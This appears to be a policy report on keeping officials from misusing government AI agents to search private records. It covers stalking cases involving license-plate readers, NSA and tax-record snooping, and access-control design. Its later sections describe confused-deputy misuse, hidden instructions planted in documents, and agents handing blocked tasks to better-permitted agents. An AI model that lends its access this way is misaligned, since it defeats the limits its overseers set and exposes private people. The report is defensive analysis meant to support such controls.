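# Preventing Officials from Misusing Government AI Agents for Personal Ends

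## Insider misuse in government and what AI agents change

Government employees work with records that the public cannot see, such as criminal histories, tax returns, border crossings, home addresses and the places a car has been. Insider misuse is the use of legitimately granted access for a purpose the employer has not authorized. Examples include a police officer looking up a former partner's address, a tax clerk reading a celebrity's file out of curiosity, and a border official checking a name as a favor to a friend. Officials have done these things for as long as they have had databases. Agencies have now begun to give their staff AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as databases, email or case files. An official can use such an agent for personal ends as easily as for official ones, unless something stops the request or exposes it afterwards.

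### What counts as insider misuse

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, defines a human insider as anyone who breaks the trust placed in them by acting in ways that could do harm. The insider exploits, or intends to exploit, the access an organization has given them to things it values. This definition covers fraud, sabotage, blackmail and espionage as well as snooping, and most of the consequences the paper lists are the organization's own losses of money, data, reputation and commercial advantage. When an official misuses government records for personal ends, however, the first victim is usually a private person outside the organization, who may never learn that anyone searched their records.

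Martin and Mercer also sort insiders by several characteristics, two of which help distinguish personal misuse from similar acts. One is intentionality, the extent to which the person acts deliberately and knows the act is illicit. An investigator who mistypes a plate number and pulls up a stranger's car has made an honest error. The other is external influence. A spy for another state also exploits legitimate access, but a foreign service picks the targets, while the officer who follows an ex has no sponsor and usually no plan beyond the next search. Martin and Mercer rank insiders who spy for another state as having the greatest potential to cause harm.

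Leaking is harder to separate, because leakers also act on purpose and often alone. A leak is defined by where the information goes, such as to a journalist or the public, and the leaker may have read the document as part of their normal work. The categories can overlap, as when an officer improperly looks up addresses and sells them to a private detective.

Abuse ordered by an agency's leaders is a different problem. If a police chief tells a unit to track the mayor's critics, the officers are following instructions, and their employer has authorized the purpose, however wrongly. Governments write separate rules for that. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), for example, barred US agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. Such a prohibition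 governs what an agency plans to do, and an analyst who looks up a neighbor is acting outside those plans. Leaders can also be insider misusers. A chief who runs a plate search on a former spouse is one, and the case is harder to deal with because the people who might object report to the chief.

Martin and Mercer also observe that most known insiders turned harmful after they had joined, so vetting applicants will miss many of them. They add that insiders typically pick up more access than they were first given for their role. An agent that works with an official's permissions inherits that extra access.

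*I'm Sorry Dave* is mainly about AI systems that become insiders and act against the organizations that trust them. That concern is real but separate from the misuse discussed here, in which the agent does what an official asks and the official is at fault for the request.

### How an agent reaches government data

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that independently take actions toward complex goals, using external tools, with limited human oversight. An agent runs in a loop, unlike an ordinary chatbot, which produces an answer from its training and whatever the user pastes in.

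Suppose an investigator asks an AI agent to find out who owns the gray pickup seen outside the Mill Street warehouse on Tuesday night, and whether the owner has any open cases. The agent's software passes this instruction to a language model, along with a list of available tools and a short description of each. The model returns a structured request to one of those tools, perhaps the database behind a license-plate reader, a roadside camera that records passing plates for police to search. The software runs the search and returns the result to the model. The model then uses the plate number to request a search of the vehicle registry, and the owner's name to request a search of the case files. When it has enough information, it writes a summary. The instruction and everything that follows from it make up one task, and each database search is a query. This task took at least three queries,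 all written by the model rather than the investigator.

Agency databases require an account, so the agency has to decide whose account the agent will use. One option is delegated authority, in which the agent has the same permissions as the official it is acting for. The alternative is to give the agent its own standing account, with permissions broad enough to serve everyone, and rely on the software between the user and the database to limit what each user can see. The choice affects both what a dishonest official can access and whose name appears in the records.

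### How many officials have these tools

Access to AI has spread quickly across the US government. In April 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, launched a program called OneGov to buy technology at a discount for the whole government. In May 2026 a GSA official told a conference that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products through OneGov, giving "availability" to about 3.4 million people, according to GovExec's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, later reported the same number as a count of users, but it includes employees who have never opened the software. In September, when GSA announced a 27-month discount on OpenAI's ChatGPT models, it said roughly 3.5 million federal employees had access.

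The military's numbers come closer to actual use. The Defense Department opened an AI portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025, and by the following September it was offering ChatGPT and Grok there to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). That month a senior official said that 1.7 million of them had used the portal, about half a million almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Before the current administration, the department had about 80,000 users of generative AI. Only a day after Harper's report, another article gave an official figure of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two figures conflict, since more people cannot have used the portal in one week than have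 ever used it. Perhaps the officials used counts from different dates, or one of them was counting accounts rather than people.

Most of this is probably chat, and someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up a memo cannot stalk anyone with it. No government appears to have published the more relevant number, which is how many agents are connected to records about people, so the available figures are only a rough guide. Defense personnel had built 100,000 agents by April 2026, according to Harper. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later promotional page sponsored by Google, puts the total above half a million, with 40,000 in the first week. Google sells the software used to build them, and many are likely to be small assistants with a saved set of instructions. Civilian agencies can also buy agents through a GSA discount agreement with the software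 company CORAS that covers "agentic workflows". The Pentagon also intends to put the leading models on its secret and top-secret networks, where the records are much more sensitive than office correspondence.

AI agents come closest to ordinary people's private lives in police departments. Flock Safety, which has license-plate readers in more than 6,000 American communities, announced in August 2025 that officers would be able to search records and images in everyday language, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). It has since built OS Investigate, which is much closer to an agent. The tool draws on plate scans, police case files, arrest records, emergency dispatch logs and commercial identity databases, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, which cites an investigation by the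 magazine WIRED. Flock told WIRED that the tool was still in development with a small group of police partners and might change before any wider release.

News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) describes New Jersey police departments that use AI to look for clues in a decades-old disappearance, track pedestrians and motorists by camera, and draft incident reports.

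Rules have not kept pace with AI. The FBI sets security requirements for any agency that handles criminal justice data, and the June 2026 version of that policy has no rule on generative AI. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, searched the full text and found the words "artificial intelligence" once, in a passage on detecting malware. The policy's general requirements presumably still apply when an agent does the searching, but nobody wrote them with agents in mind. Handlogten was looking for guidance on staff who use unapproved chatbots, for instance on a personal phone. Such use limits what an agency can achieve by controlling its own agents, because controls inside an official system no longer protect a case file once an officer copies it out.

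### What agents change

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an official misusing an AI agent for personal ends. The misuse on record involves search tools that a person operates. For example, Morales reported for CNN that a Kentucky officer allegedly used a license-plate reader system to track an ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. The lack of cases involving agents offers little reassurance, because agents that can access personal records are new, at least one of the most capable is still in testing, and agencies find misuse only where someone looks for it.

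So the evidence has to come from older search systems. It should still be a good guide to who misuses access, why they do it, and how institutions treat them when they are caught. It is a poorer guide to how much one person can do in a short time and what the traces will look like. Agents bring five changes on those points, though the basis for these claims is, for now, product descriptions and reasoning about how agents work.

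The most obvious change is that one request can set off many searches across many databases. An officer with an ordinary plate-reader account types in a plate and gets back a list of sightings. To find a home address, relatives and a phone number, the officer has to log in to other systems, learn how each one works and take the time to search them. OS Investigate can attach all of those to a plate, along with online accounts. Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police*, which quotes WIRED, puts the number of tools available to the AI at 45. One of the ready-made prompts that WIRED found is for identifying people arrested more than twice in two years, mapping their homes and producing a detailed "workup" on three of them. In an interview with Police1, a trade publication, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, described searching every camera in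 a city, picking out cars that tail armored trucks, checking for prior arrests and notifying someone, "all in under a minute." Langley is promoting his company's product, but even if the process takes ten minutes, most of the labor that used to discourage casual snooping is gone.

AI agents may also make misuse easier to detect. When an official searches five separate databases, each records only a fragment of the activity, and every fragment can look ordinary. An agent receives the whole request in one place and in plain words. An agency that examines requests when the agent receives them may understand the purpose of a search better than it could from the separate database entries.

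Agents can also find a person by description, without a name. Of the OS Investigate prompts that WIRED examined, 19 concerned patterns of movement, and 14 needed no plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a period and a behavior, and the tool returns the people or vehicles that fit. Other searches use a physical description within an area drawn on a map. An official looking for an ex who has moved away could ask for small blue cars that pass a particular gym on weekday evenings, and then for the address linked to the most likely one. A reviewer who checks searches against the names of officials' relatives and former partners would find no match, because the name appears only in the answer.

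WIRED's reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's own login pages. They could read the prompts and search forms but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, so the finished product may block some of what the prompts suggest. Flock did not dispute the features. In August it announced safeguards for its existing products, including automatic lockouts for unusual activity, a case code on every search by the end of 2026, and a default limit of seven days on keeping data. The shorter retention period would limit pattern searches wherever a department accepts it. For example, one prompt looks for the vehicles seen most often in a neighborhood over the past 14 days, and half of that history would no longer exist. Flock designed the case codes and lockouts around searches that a person starts, and critics told WIRED that these safeguards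 may not capture leads the software generates by itself.

A third change is that agents can act on records as well as read them. An agent with the right tools can alter an entry, send a notice or open a case. The harm from a prying search may end with the invasion of privacy if the official does nothing further, but a false entry keeps causing harm when other people rely on it, as when an officer at a traffic stop reads a false warning flag or a benefits office suspends a payment. Officials with permission to edit records could always do this by hand, but with an agent they can do it faster and to more people, and the result may look like routine automated output. There is less public evidence about agents acting on records than about agents searching them. Vendors advertise agents that carry out workflows, but most accounts of government use concern finding information and drafting text,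 and how many agents can write to official records is unknown.

The argument about colleagues comes from work on a much larger danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, examines how a small group might seize a state. Would-be rulers have always needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall or talk. If AI systems can do the work, rulers no longer need their cooperation, and a check on power is lost. The same reasoning applies within an office. An investigator who wanted a full profile of someone might once have had to ask a crime analyst to assemble it, and the analyst could have asked which case it was for. Langley told Police1 that Flock's tool automates in a minute what crime analysts now take days to do, and an investigator who uses it instead of an analyst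 does not face that question.

Removing the need for a colleague matters more for misuse that used to involve several people, such as compiling a dossier on a rival or fabricating a case. It matters less for snooping, such as looking up an ex, which officials could already do alone. The Kentucky officer allegedly ran 2,000 searches without anyone's help. The argument also assumes that an agent will comply where a person would have refused. A model that reliably refused improper requests would restore some of the check that colleagues provided, and would also constrain officials who snoop alone.

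Finally, the log may identify the agent but not the official. A log is the stored record of who asked for what, when and why, and what the system did. If an agent reaches a database through its own standing account, the database's log will show that account thousands of times a day, whichever official was using the agent. The official's name is in a separate log kept by the agent's software, and an investigator has to match the two. Delegated authority keeps the official's name on each query, but the entry may not show whether the official asked for that search or the model added it as a step in another task, so an accused official could plausibly blame the software.

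Someone also has to keep the agent's log. In August 2026 the US National Archives told agencies in a memo that they need not retain AI material made for "personal convenience", such as unused query results, according to Will. They must retain it when staff rely on it for decisions, use it for official business or circulate it. This rule is sensible for archiving but poorly suited to catching misuse, because a search for an ex's address supports no decision and goes into no file, so it resembles the material an agency may discard. The memo covers federal records and does not stop an agency from keeping security logs for other reasons. But an agency that followed only the memo could delete evidence it would later need to investigate misuse.

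### An example agency and the path of a request

Comparing controls requires figures that no agency has published, so the example agency and all its figures are invented. The agency employs 2,000 investigators, who each give an AI agent 20 tasks per working day. Over 250 working days, that comes to 10 million tasks a year. Ten of the investigators misuse the agent, each running 50 improper tasks a year, for a total of 500.

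One investigator in 200 is then a misuser, but only one task in 20,000 is improper. Even among the misusers' own tasks, only 50 out of 5,000, or one in 100, are improper. The true rate at a real agency might be ten times higher or lower, and nobody can say which, because undetected misuse isn't counted. Even at ten times the rate, only one task in 2,000 would be improper.

Suppose one of the ten asks the agent where a former partner now lives. The first safeguards are limits on access and purpose. The agent may be unable to reach address records for this investigator, and a purpose limitation (a rule that data or a tool may be used only for stated and permitted purposes) may require the search to be tied to a real case. The model may also refuse the request. If the agency has a two-person rule for such searches, the task then waits until a second authorized person approves it. The investigator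 can skip that approval by claiming emergency access, which is meant for cases where life or safety is at stake and is reviewed afterwards. If the search goes ahead, a log should record it, and a later audit, in which people or software review the logs, may pick it out from the other 10 million tasks. Supervisors, prosecutors or the inspector general (the internal watchdog of a US agency) then have to establish what happened and punish it, and someone has to tell the former partner, weeks or months after the investigator got the address.

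## Recorded cases and how they came to light

The invented investigator who wants a former partner's address has many real counterparts. One of the earliest well-documented sets of cases comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

### Twelve cases at the National Security Agency

In 2013, Edward Snowden exposed the scale of the NSA's surveillance. That August, Senator Charles Grassley asked how often the agency's employees had deliberately misused it. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with a letter describing 12 confirmed cases since January 2003. It had two more investigations open and was considering a third. The cases became known as LOVEINT, a play on SIGINT, the abbreviation for signals intelligence.

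At least eight of the 12 employees had targeted a current or former partner. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and used the agency's system to intercept calls on that number, which captured her husband's voice. A man posted abroad intercepted and listened to the phone calls of nine foreign women over about five years. A member of the military ran searches on six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and later testified that he had wanted to practice. Two cases clearly had nothing to do with romance. In one, an analyst looked into a relative of a legitimate target, and in the other, a service member searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn its language.

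Sorted by how the agency found out, the 12 cases look like this:

| How the agency found out | Cases | Time from first misuse to discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph or other admission | 5 | About seven years; about two years; within the same year (two cases); not stated | Four retired or resigned before any discipline; one received a reprimand and a ten-day suspension |
| A victim's suspicion | 1 | About five years | Suspension without pay, then resignation |
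| Log audit | 4 | Four days; within the same year (three cases) | Two demotions with half pay for two months; one written reprimand; one loss of access |
| Not stated | 2 | Not stated; the misuse ran from 2001 to 2003 in one case and from 2005 to 2006 in the other | Both resigned |

The inspector general's letter attributes four of the discoveries to audits of the search logs. In a fifth case, which the table lists as "not stated", the agency's compliance office reported the employee, but the letter does not show how the office knew. Press counts of the letter differ. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, credited only two of the discoveries to an audit or other internal check.

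When audits caught someone, they did so quickly, while the longest-running cases came out through a confession or a suspicious lover. The quick catches don't show that the audits were reliable, because misuse that an audit misses is recorded only if it surfaces some other way. For example, a man searched for his girlfriend's phone number out of curiosity in 2004, and the agency learned of it only in 2011, when he was about to take a routine polygraph. Three of the 12 cases surfaced through polygraph tests, which most government employers do not give to serving staff, so an agency with the same audits but no polygraphs would probably never have learned of them.

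All four audit discoveries date from 2005 or later, so the NSA's auditing may have improved during the decade. It still had gaps in 2011, when an employee admitted during an unrelated investigation that she routinely entered foreign phone numbers she got in social settings.

### Police and license-plate readers

By 2026 journalists had many more cases to work with. In August, The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* counted at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using license-plate readers for unauthorized purposes. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the targets were wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women the officers wanted to meet. The true number may be higher, because in other cases the authorities did not say whom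 the officer had searched for.

One case shows how long a victim can go without knowing how she is being tracked. The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, allegedly looked up the cars of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. The searches for the woman's car ran for about 13 months, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. He texted her about her errands, sometimes within minutes. She put up cameras at home, bought a hidden-camera detector and took her car to a mechanic three times to check for trackers. In July 2024, when she pressed him, he told her he had used a "Flock camera" and would never look again.

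She learned the real number months later from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released by police departments and lets people check their own plates against about 243 million searches. In August 2025 she asked for a restraining order, but a judge refused, saying she had no evidence for her stalking allegations. The judge suggested that she complain to the sheriff's office, which passed the case to state investigators. They arrested the chief that November, and he died before trial.

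The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) is a longer list, covering automated license plate readers (ALPRs). The institute, a civil liberties law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, compiles it from media reports and public records. By early December 2026 the database held 279 incidents, but many are not insider misuse. In 36, a camera misread a plate or an officer misinterpreted the data. Another 28 are classed as "other misuse", mostly agencies sharing data improperly or breaking their own policies. That leaves 82 incidents of stalking, 131 of "non-law-enforcement use" and two without a category.

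The 213 stalking and non-law-enforcement entries are the closest equivalent to the Post's 50 officers. They are individually weaker evidence, because many record only that an officer faced discipline for "unspecified misuse" and a large share are still allegations.

The list has grown very fast. In the spring of 2026, the Institute for Justice knew of at least 14 cases of romantic stalking, according to Techdirt's *To The Surprise Of No One, Cops Are Using ALPR Cameras*. By November, the running list in the institute's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* had reached 90. The broader database held more than 140 incidents when it opened on August 12, according to the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). It held 170 two weeks later, according to Jarrett's *Database Shows Abuse of License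 Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (2026), and 197 by early September.

Much of the increase must come from people looking harder, since officers are unlikely to have doubled their misuse in four months and some of the newer entries concern searches made in 2024 and 2025. The distribution of cases by state shows a similar effect. Jarrett reports that 57 of the 170 incidents came from Georgia and attributes this to the state's early adoption of the cameras. Another likely reason is that Georgia treats plate-reader misuse as a specific crime, so an offender there is more likely to be arrested and to appear in the news.

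### Tax records and a Queensland inquiry

Police plate searches get so much attention partly because outsiders can sometimes read the logs. Figures on other kinds of records have to come from official reviews. One such review is *Security of Taxpayer Information*, published in 2022 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. From fiscal year 2012 through 2021, the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, closed about 1,700 investigations into employees suspected of willfully looking at tax records without authorization. It found violations in a little over a quarter of them, or roughly 45 a year. Most of the employees found in violation resigned or were suspended or removed.

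Almost three-quarters of the suspicions did not lead to a finding. Some of those employees presumably had a proper reason to open the file, and the evidence against others may have been too weak. The Post's 50 and the institute's 213 also include people not yet found to have done anything wrong. The police accusations may be better supported, since many became public only after a department had read its logs and fired, suspended or charged someone.

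The problem extends beyond the police and the United States. In 2019, Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission, in Australia, held public hearings on the misuse of confidential information, and it published its report, *Operation Impala*, the following year. The commission examined seven public bodies, covering the police, prisons, schools, hospitals and transport, and recommended a new criminal offense for public officers who misuse such information. Nurses and school administrators have records on almost everyone in their area, the sort of records an office AI agent would be connected to.

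### Motives, repetition and rank

Jealousy and the wish to control a partner are the most common recorded motives, but officers have also run searches as favors. According to the Institute for Justice, a San Jose officer allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser, and a Charlotte officer looked up an undercover investigator's vehicle at a drug suspect's request. These two searches may have been more dangerous than many by jealous ex-partners, because each could have led a violent or frightened person to someone in hiding.

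Other searches served almost no purpose. Abusaid and Rolfes (2026) reported in *3 more Georgia police officers fired over alleged Flock camera misuse* that three officers in Fayetteville, Georgia, lost their jobs for allegedly looking up their own plates or those of people they knew. A South Carolina lieutenant allegedly ran 2,700 searches on himself, fellow deputies and other acquaintances. One of the NSA employees searched for his own name to see whether anyone was discussing his travel.

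Offenders often give explanations that sound partly official. The NSA employee who entered phone numbers she got in social settings said she was making sure she was not talking to "shady characters". An Idaho sheriff who repeatedly searched for his wife's car argued that he was checking the system's reliability. A Wisconsin officer labeled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint quoted by The Washington Post. An official could give an AI agent the same explanations, and a little more detail would probably make them more convincing. A control that only requires a reason will therefore stop few of these people.

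The number of plate-reader searches varies widely from case to case. Two investigators in Hall County, Georgia, lost their jobs, one over two improper searches and the other over four. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, is accused of more than 10,000 searches aimed at a former girlfriend and her acquaintances, and an Indiana deputy faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 searches. Counts in the hundreds are common. A plate reader shows where a car was when it last passed a camera, so anyone who wants to follow a person has to keep searching.

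Such repetition is the clearest trace these officers leave. Hundreds of searches for one plate, with no case attached, are easy to spot once somebody reads the log. AI agents may make it less obvious. An official could tell an agent to report each evening where a certain car had been, replacing months of manual searches with a single request. The database would still log the agent's queries, but they could look like a routine automated job, and a reviewer who counted the official's requests would find only one. Plate-reader systems already offer a simpler version of this, the watch list, which alerts an officer whenever a listed car passes a camera. A Florida deputy allegedly put a young actress on one and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her.

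The example agency's figure of 50 improper tasks per misuser may therefore be too high for agents, even if the harm to each victim stays the same.

People of every rank have been accused of misuse, including police chiefs, patrol officers, dispatchers, a sheriff's secretary, a school resource officer and a detective assigned to investigate another officer's misuse. Some relied on a colleague's access. An Indianapolis officer allegedly tracked his ex-wife more than 1,000 times through a colleague's login, and a Hall County deputy ran ten searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system. In Akron, Ohio, an officer was able to keep searching while on leave and again while suspended.

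Most of the known targets are women, but the offenders are more mixed. The institute's list includes several women accused of tracking former partners or a boyfriend's ex-wife.

### How cases come to light

Victims exposed most of the romantic cases. The Institute for Justice analyzed dozens and found that internal investigations had first uncovered only a few. More often, a victim went to the police, usually to report stalking in general, and the searches were discovered later. Some victims first learned of the searches when an internal-affairs investigator called them.

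Many victims could report the misuse only because the officer had revealed it to them. A Kansas lieutenant texted his ex-wife a description of the restaurant where she had just celebrated her birthday. A Pennsylvania officer sent his wife a screenshot of her license plate in the search results. A Florida officer showed his girlfriend footage of her own car on a video call. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Washington Post that an abuser's goal is "to make themselves seem omniscient and omnipotent". An abuser with that goal wants the victim to know about the surveillance.

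An official who sells an address or reads a neighbor's file out of curiosity has good reason to keep quiet about it. The recorded cases therefore probably overrepresent jealous partners relative to curious snoops, informers and sellers of data. Controls designed around the known cases, such as checking searches against the names of officials' relatives and former partners, could miss much of the other misuse.

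Victims also find it hard to report an officer. The woman in Braselton asked the Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" The Pennsylvania officer's wife said she had warned his department and the district attorney's office before he confronted her with a gun. He later pleaded guilty to stalking.

Colleagues sometimes notice misuse but do not always report it, and they may be inclined to protect the officer. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* quotes an affidavit about the Florida officer who made the video call. He had searched for the woman's plate at least 69 times and her parents' plates at least 39 times. A fellow officer saw an image of the woman's car on his screen while they sat in their cruisers, and told him to stop because he could get in trouble. He replied that he knew and was going to stop. In Chesterfield County, Virginia, by contrast,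 employees reported their concerns about an investigator's searches, and she was arrested.

At least ten cases in the institute's database also came to light after journalists asked questions or found patterns in the logs, though the departments involved had the same logs or better ones. The accused include a deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, who allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, and a Louisiana deputy who had looked up his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years.

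Internal audits have found more cases recently. About 16 of the database's entries on individual employees mention an audit, and all but two of those are dated between May and September 2026. In April, Flock introduced an optional tool that scans for suspicious searches, and Flock says the tool led to the firing of five officers in Albany, Georgia. Press coverage must also have pushed departments to look. On December 2, the company announced more anti-abuse technology and laid off 28% of its staff (DiRienzo, 2026, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*).

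How well these routes would work for AI agents depends on who can see the logs. Victims and reporters could find plate searches because some police departments had released their logs under public-records laws. Nobody outside the NSA can look up their own phone number in its logs, and an agency that connects AI agents to tax or immigration files is unlikely to publish what the agents searched for. Discovering misuse at such an agency would depend on internal audits, colleagues, confessions and anything the offender accidentally revealed.

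### Why 50 officers among 140,000 users is a floor

Flock has about 140,000 active users, and its officials say that a small share of them misuse the system. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in the company, told The Washington Post that the 40 or so Flock cases were "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country, and "truly a nonissue". He added that the officers in those cases would never have faced discipline without Flock.

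Fifty officers among 140,000 users is roughly one in 2,800, but that is the rate at which misuse becomes known, and the rate at which it happens could be far higher. The 50 are only the officers whose misuse somebody noticed and investigated, and a reporter or court then made public. The 140,000 include everyone whose searches nobody has ever checked. The ratio is also rough because four of the 50 cases involved other companies' systems and the cases span several years.

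In the example agency, one in 200 investigators is a misuser. If the same proportion of Flock's users were misusers, there would be 700 of them, and the 50 in the Post's count would be about 7% of the total. The proportion is invented, so 700 is not an estimate, but the calculation shows that a record of 50 cases is compatible with many times that number. Even 50 is a minimum only if most of the accusations are true, and a few may not be upheld.

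Critics doubt that most departments check their logs, and some experts told the Post they suspected that officials would find more misuse if they did. The Institute for Justice found that an officer in Norfolk, Virginia, had repeatedly entered "la la la la" as the reason for a search without anyone noticing. A fired officer in Niceville, Florida, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in his department used the system improperly, but the police chief said an audit had found only one person out of compliance. Both have an interest in their version, since widespread misuse would make the officer's conduct look normal and reflect badly on the chief.

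Ulevitch is right that the logs made many of the cases provable, including the one against the Braselton chief. But a log can prove misuse only after someone reads it, and in the romantic cases someone usually did so because the victim had already complained. The Center for Public Integrity noted in 2013 that the NSA's low total of 12 cases could mean either that employees were extraordinarily well disciplined or that the auditing was poor.

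Departments that have looked closely have often found several offenders. The institute lists seven employees of the Hall County sheriff's office who resigned or were fired in August and September 2026 alone, and eight DeKalb County officers suspended in August. These clusters don't give a rate of misuse either, because the database does not record how many people in each office had access. Audits that find nothing also rarely make the news, so the list may represent audited departments as poorly as the national total represents all users.

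To measure the real rate of misuse, an agency would have to pick users at random and check whether every search they ran was tied to an actual case. That would take a lot of work, and no police department appears to have published such a study.

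## Limiting what an official's agent can reach and for what purpose

Nearly everyone in the recorded cases had a working login, sometimes a colleague's, to the system they misused. An agency's first chance to stop an improper request comes when it decides how much each login can reach. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its current work requires. This is hard to apply to investigators because a detective cannot know in January whose address a case will depend on in June. The easy answer is to give every detective access to everyone's address. An AI agent makes least privilege even harder to apply because it may have permissions of its own.

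### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can work through its own standing account, called a service account, or with the delegated authority of the official who instructed it. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide by the deputy security chief of the AI company Anthropic, describes a spectrum from a service account that does one narrow job with no person's identity attached to an employee at the keyboard who works with an agent and answers for the result. Clinton finds accountability most ambiguous in between, where an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems that the person is not watching. Many investigators' agents would fall in this middle range, since the investigator reads the agent's summary but not the searches behind it.

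The crudest way for a person to delegate to an agent is to give it their username and password. A database then cannot tell the agent from the person. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this practice as common but bad. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity, bound to the identity of the person using it.

The link is usually a token, a digital pass that the agency's login system issues and each database checks. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, notes that existing token standards can record a chain of parties. A token can therefore name both the investigator and the agent, and a database that stores both names won't have a log full of identical entries from one service account.

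Tokens should also expire quickly. NIST is concerned about theft, because anyone who obtains a permanent key can use it. An official could also copy a permanent key from the agent's settings and search the database directly, skipping every check in the agent's software. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes designs in which a separate program keeps the keys, checks that the agent has permission, and runs the search for it, so neither the agent nor its user ever has a key to copy.

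### How an official can borrow an agent's access

An agent with wider access than its user can become what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do something for a person who lacks that authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the failure as an agent opening, at a user's request, something that the agent is permitted to open but the user is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and answers the request.

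Suppose the example agency's service account can read tax records because the fraud team needs them. A car-theft investigator who cannot open tax files himself asks the agent where a former partner works and what she earns. The tax database returns her file because the request comes from an authorized account. The investigator has not broken into anything, and may not know that the rules bar him from seeing the file.

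Much of the writing on confused deputies concerns outsiders who trick an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads. An insider doesn't need to trick the agent, because it is supposed to follow his instructions.

The borrowing can also happen through a second agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and passes the task to another agent that has it. According to the paper, language models are especially prone to accepting such requests because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. Clinton gives a real but benign example of one agent recruiting another. An Anthropic agent that helped staff respond to technical incidents could read logs, post messages and draft documents. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During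 an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived, and asked another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Clinton counts the episode as evidence that the controls worked. It also shows that a list of one agent's permissions does not cover everything the agent can get done.

Agencies still have a strong incentive to give agents wide access, because an agent that is often denied access is not much use. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports that Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a conference in August 2026 that AI had "completely spun" the old approach "on its head". He explained that the government had gone from least privilege to giving an agent everything it needs to operate independently. He added that agencies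 had no unified system for identifying agents, and that his office planned to start testing one that fall.

### The overlap of official, agent and case

A simple rule prevents the borrowing. A search goes ahead only if the official, the agent and the case each permit it, and only while the grant lasts. In the notation of sets:

effective permission = official's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ case's permissions

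*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorization for agents, sorts delegation into types. Under full delegation, the agent can do anything its user can. Scoped delegation gives it a subset of the user's permissions, and conditional delegation makes permissions depend on circumstances, such as the region the agent is working in. The overlap rule combines scoped and conditional delegation, with a live case as the condition.

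An investigator at the example agency might be assigned to a fraud case with 12 people named in its file.

| Records | Official may search | Agent may search | Case permits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle registry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Search runs, for the 12 people |
| Home addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Search runs, for the 12 people |
| Tax records | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| License-plate sightings | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
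| Another team's case files | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |

Blocking the tax search solves the confused deputy problem, but it does little about the investigator who wants an ex's address, because he and the agent are both entitled to search addresses. For him, the limit that matters is the case. If the address database covers 30 million people, limiting his searches to the case reduces the number he can look up to 12.

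How long access lasts also matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that in high-stakes fields an agent get access "just in time" and only for the length of the immediate task. An official who told an agent to report a certain car's movements every evening would then need a new grant each evening, tied to a case. Requiring new grants would also help when an official's status changes. The Akron officer who kept searching while suspended could do so because he still had access, and a system that checked his status before each task could have blocked those searches.

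### The state of US standards

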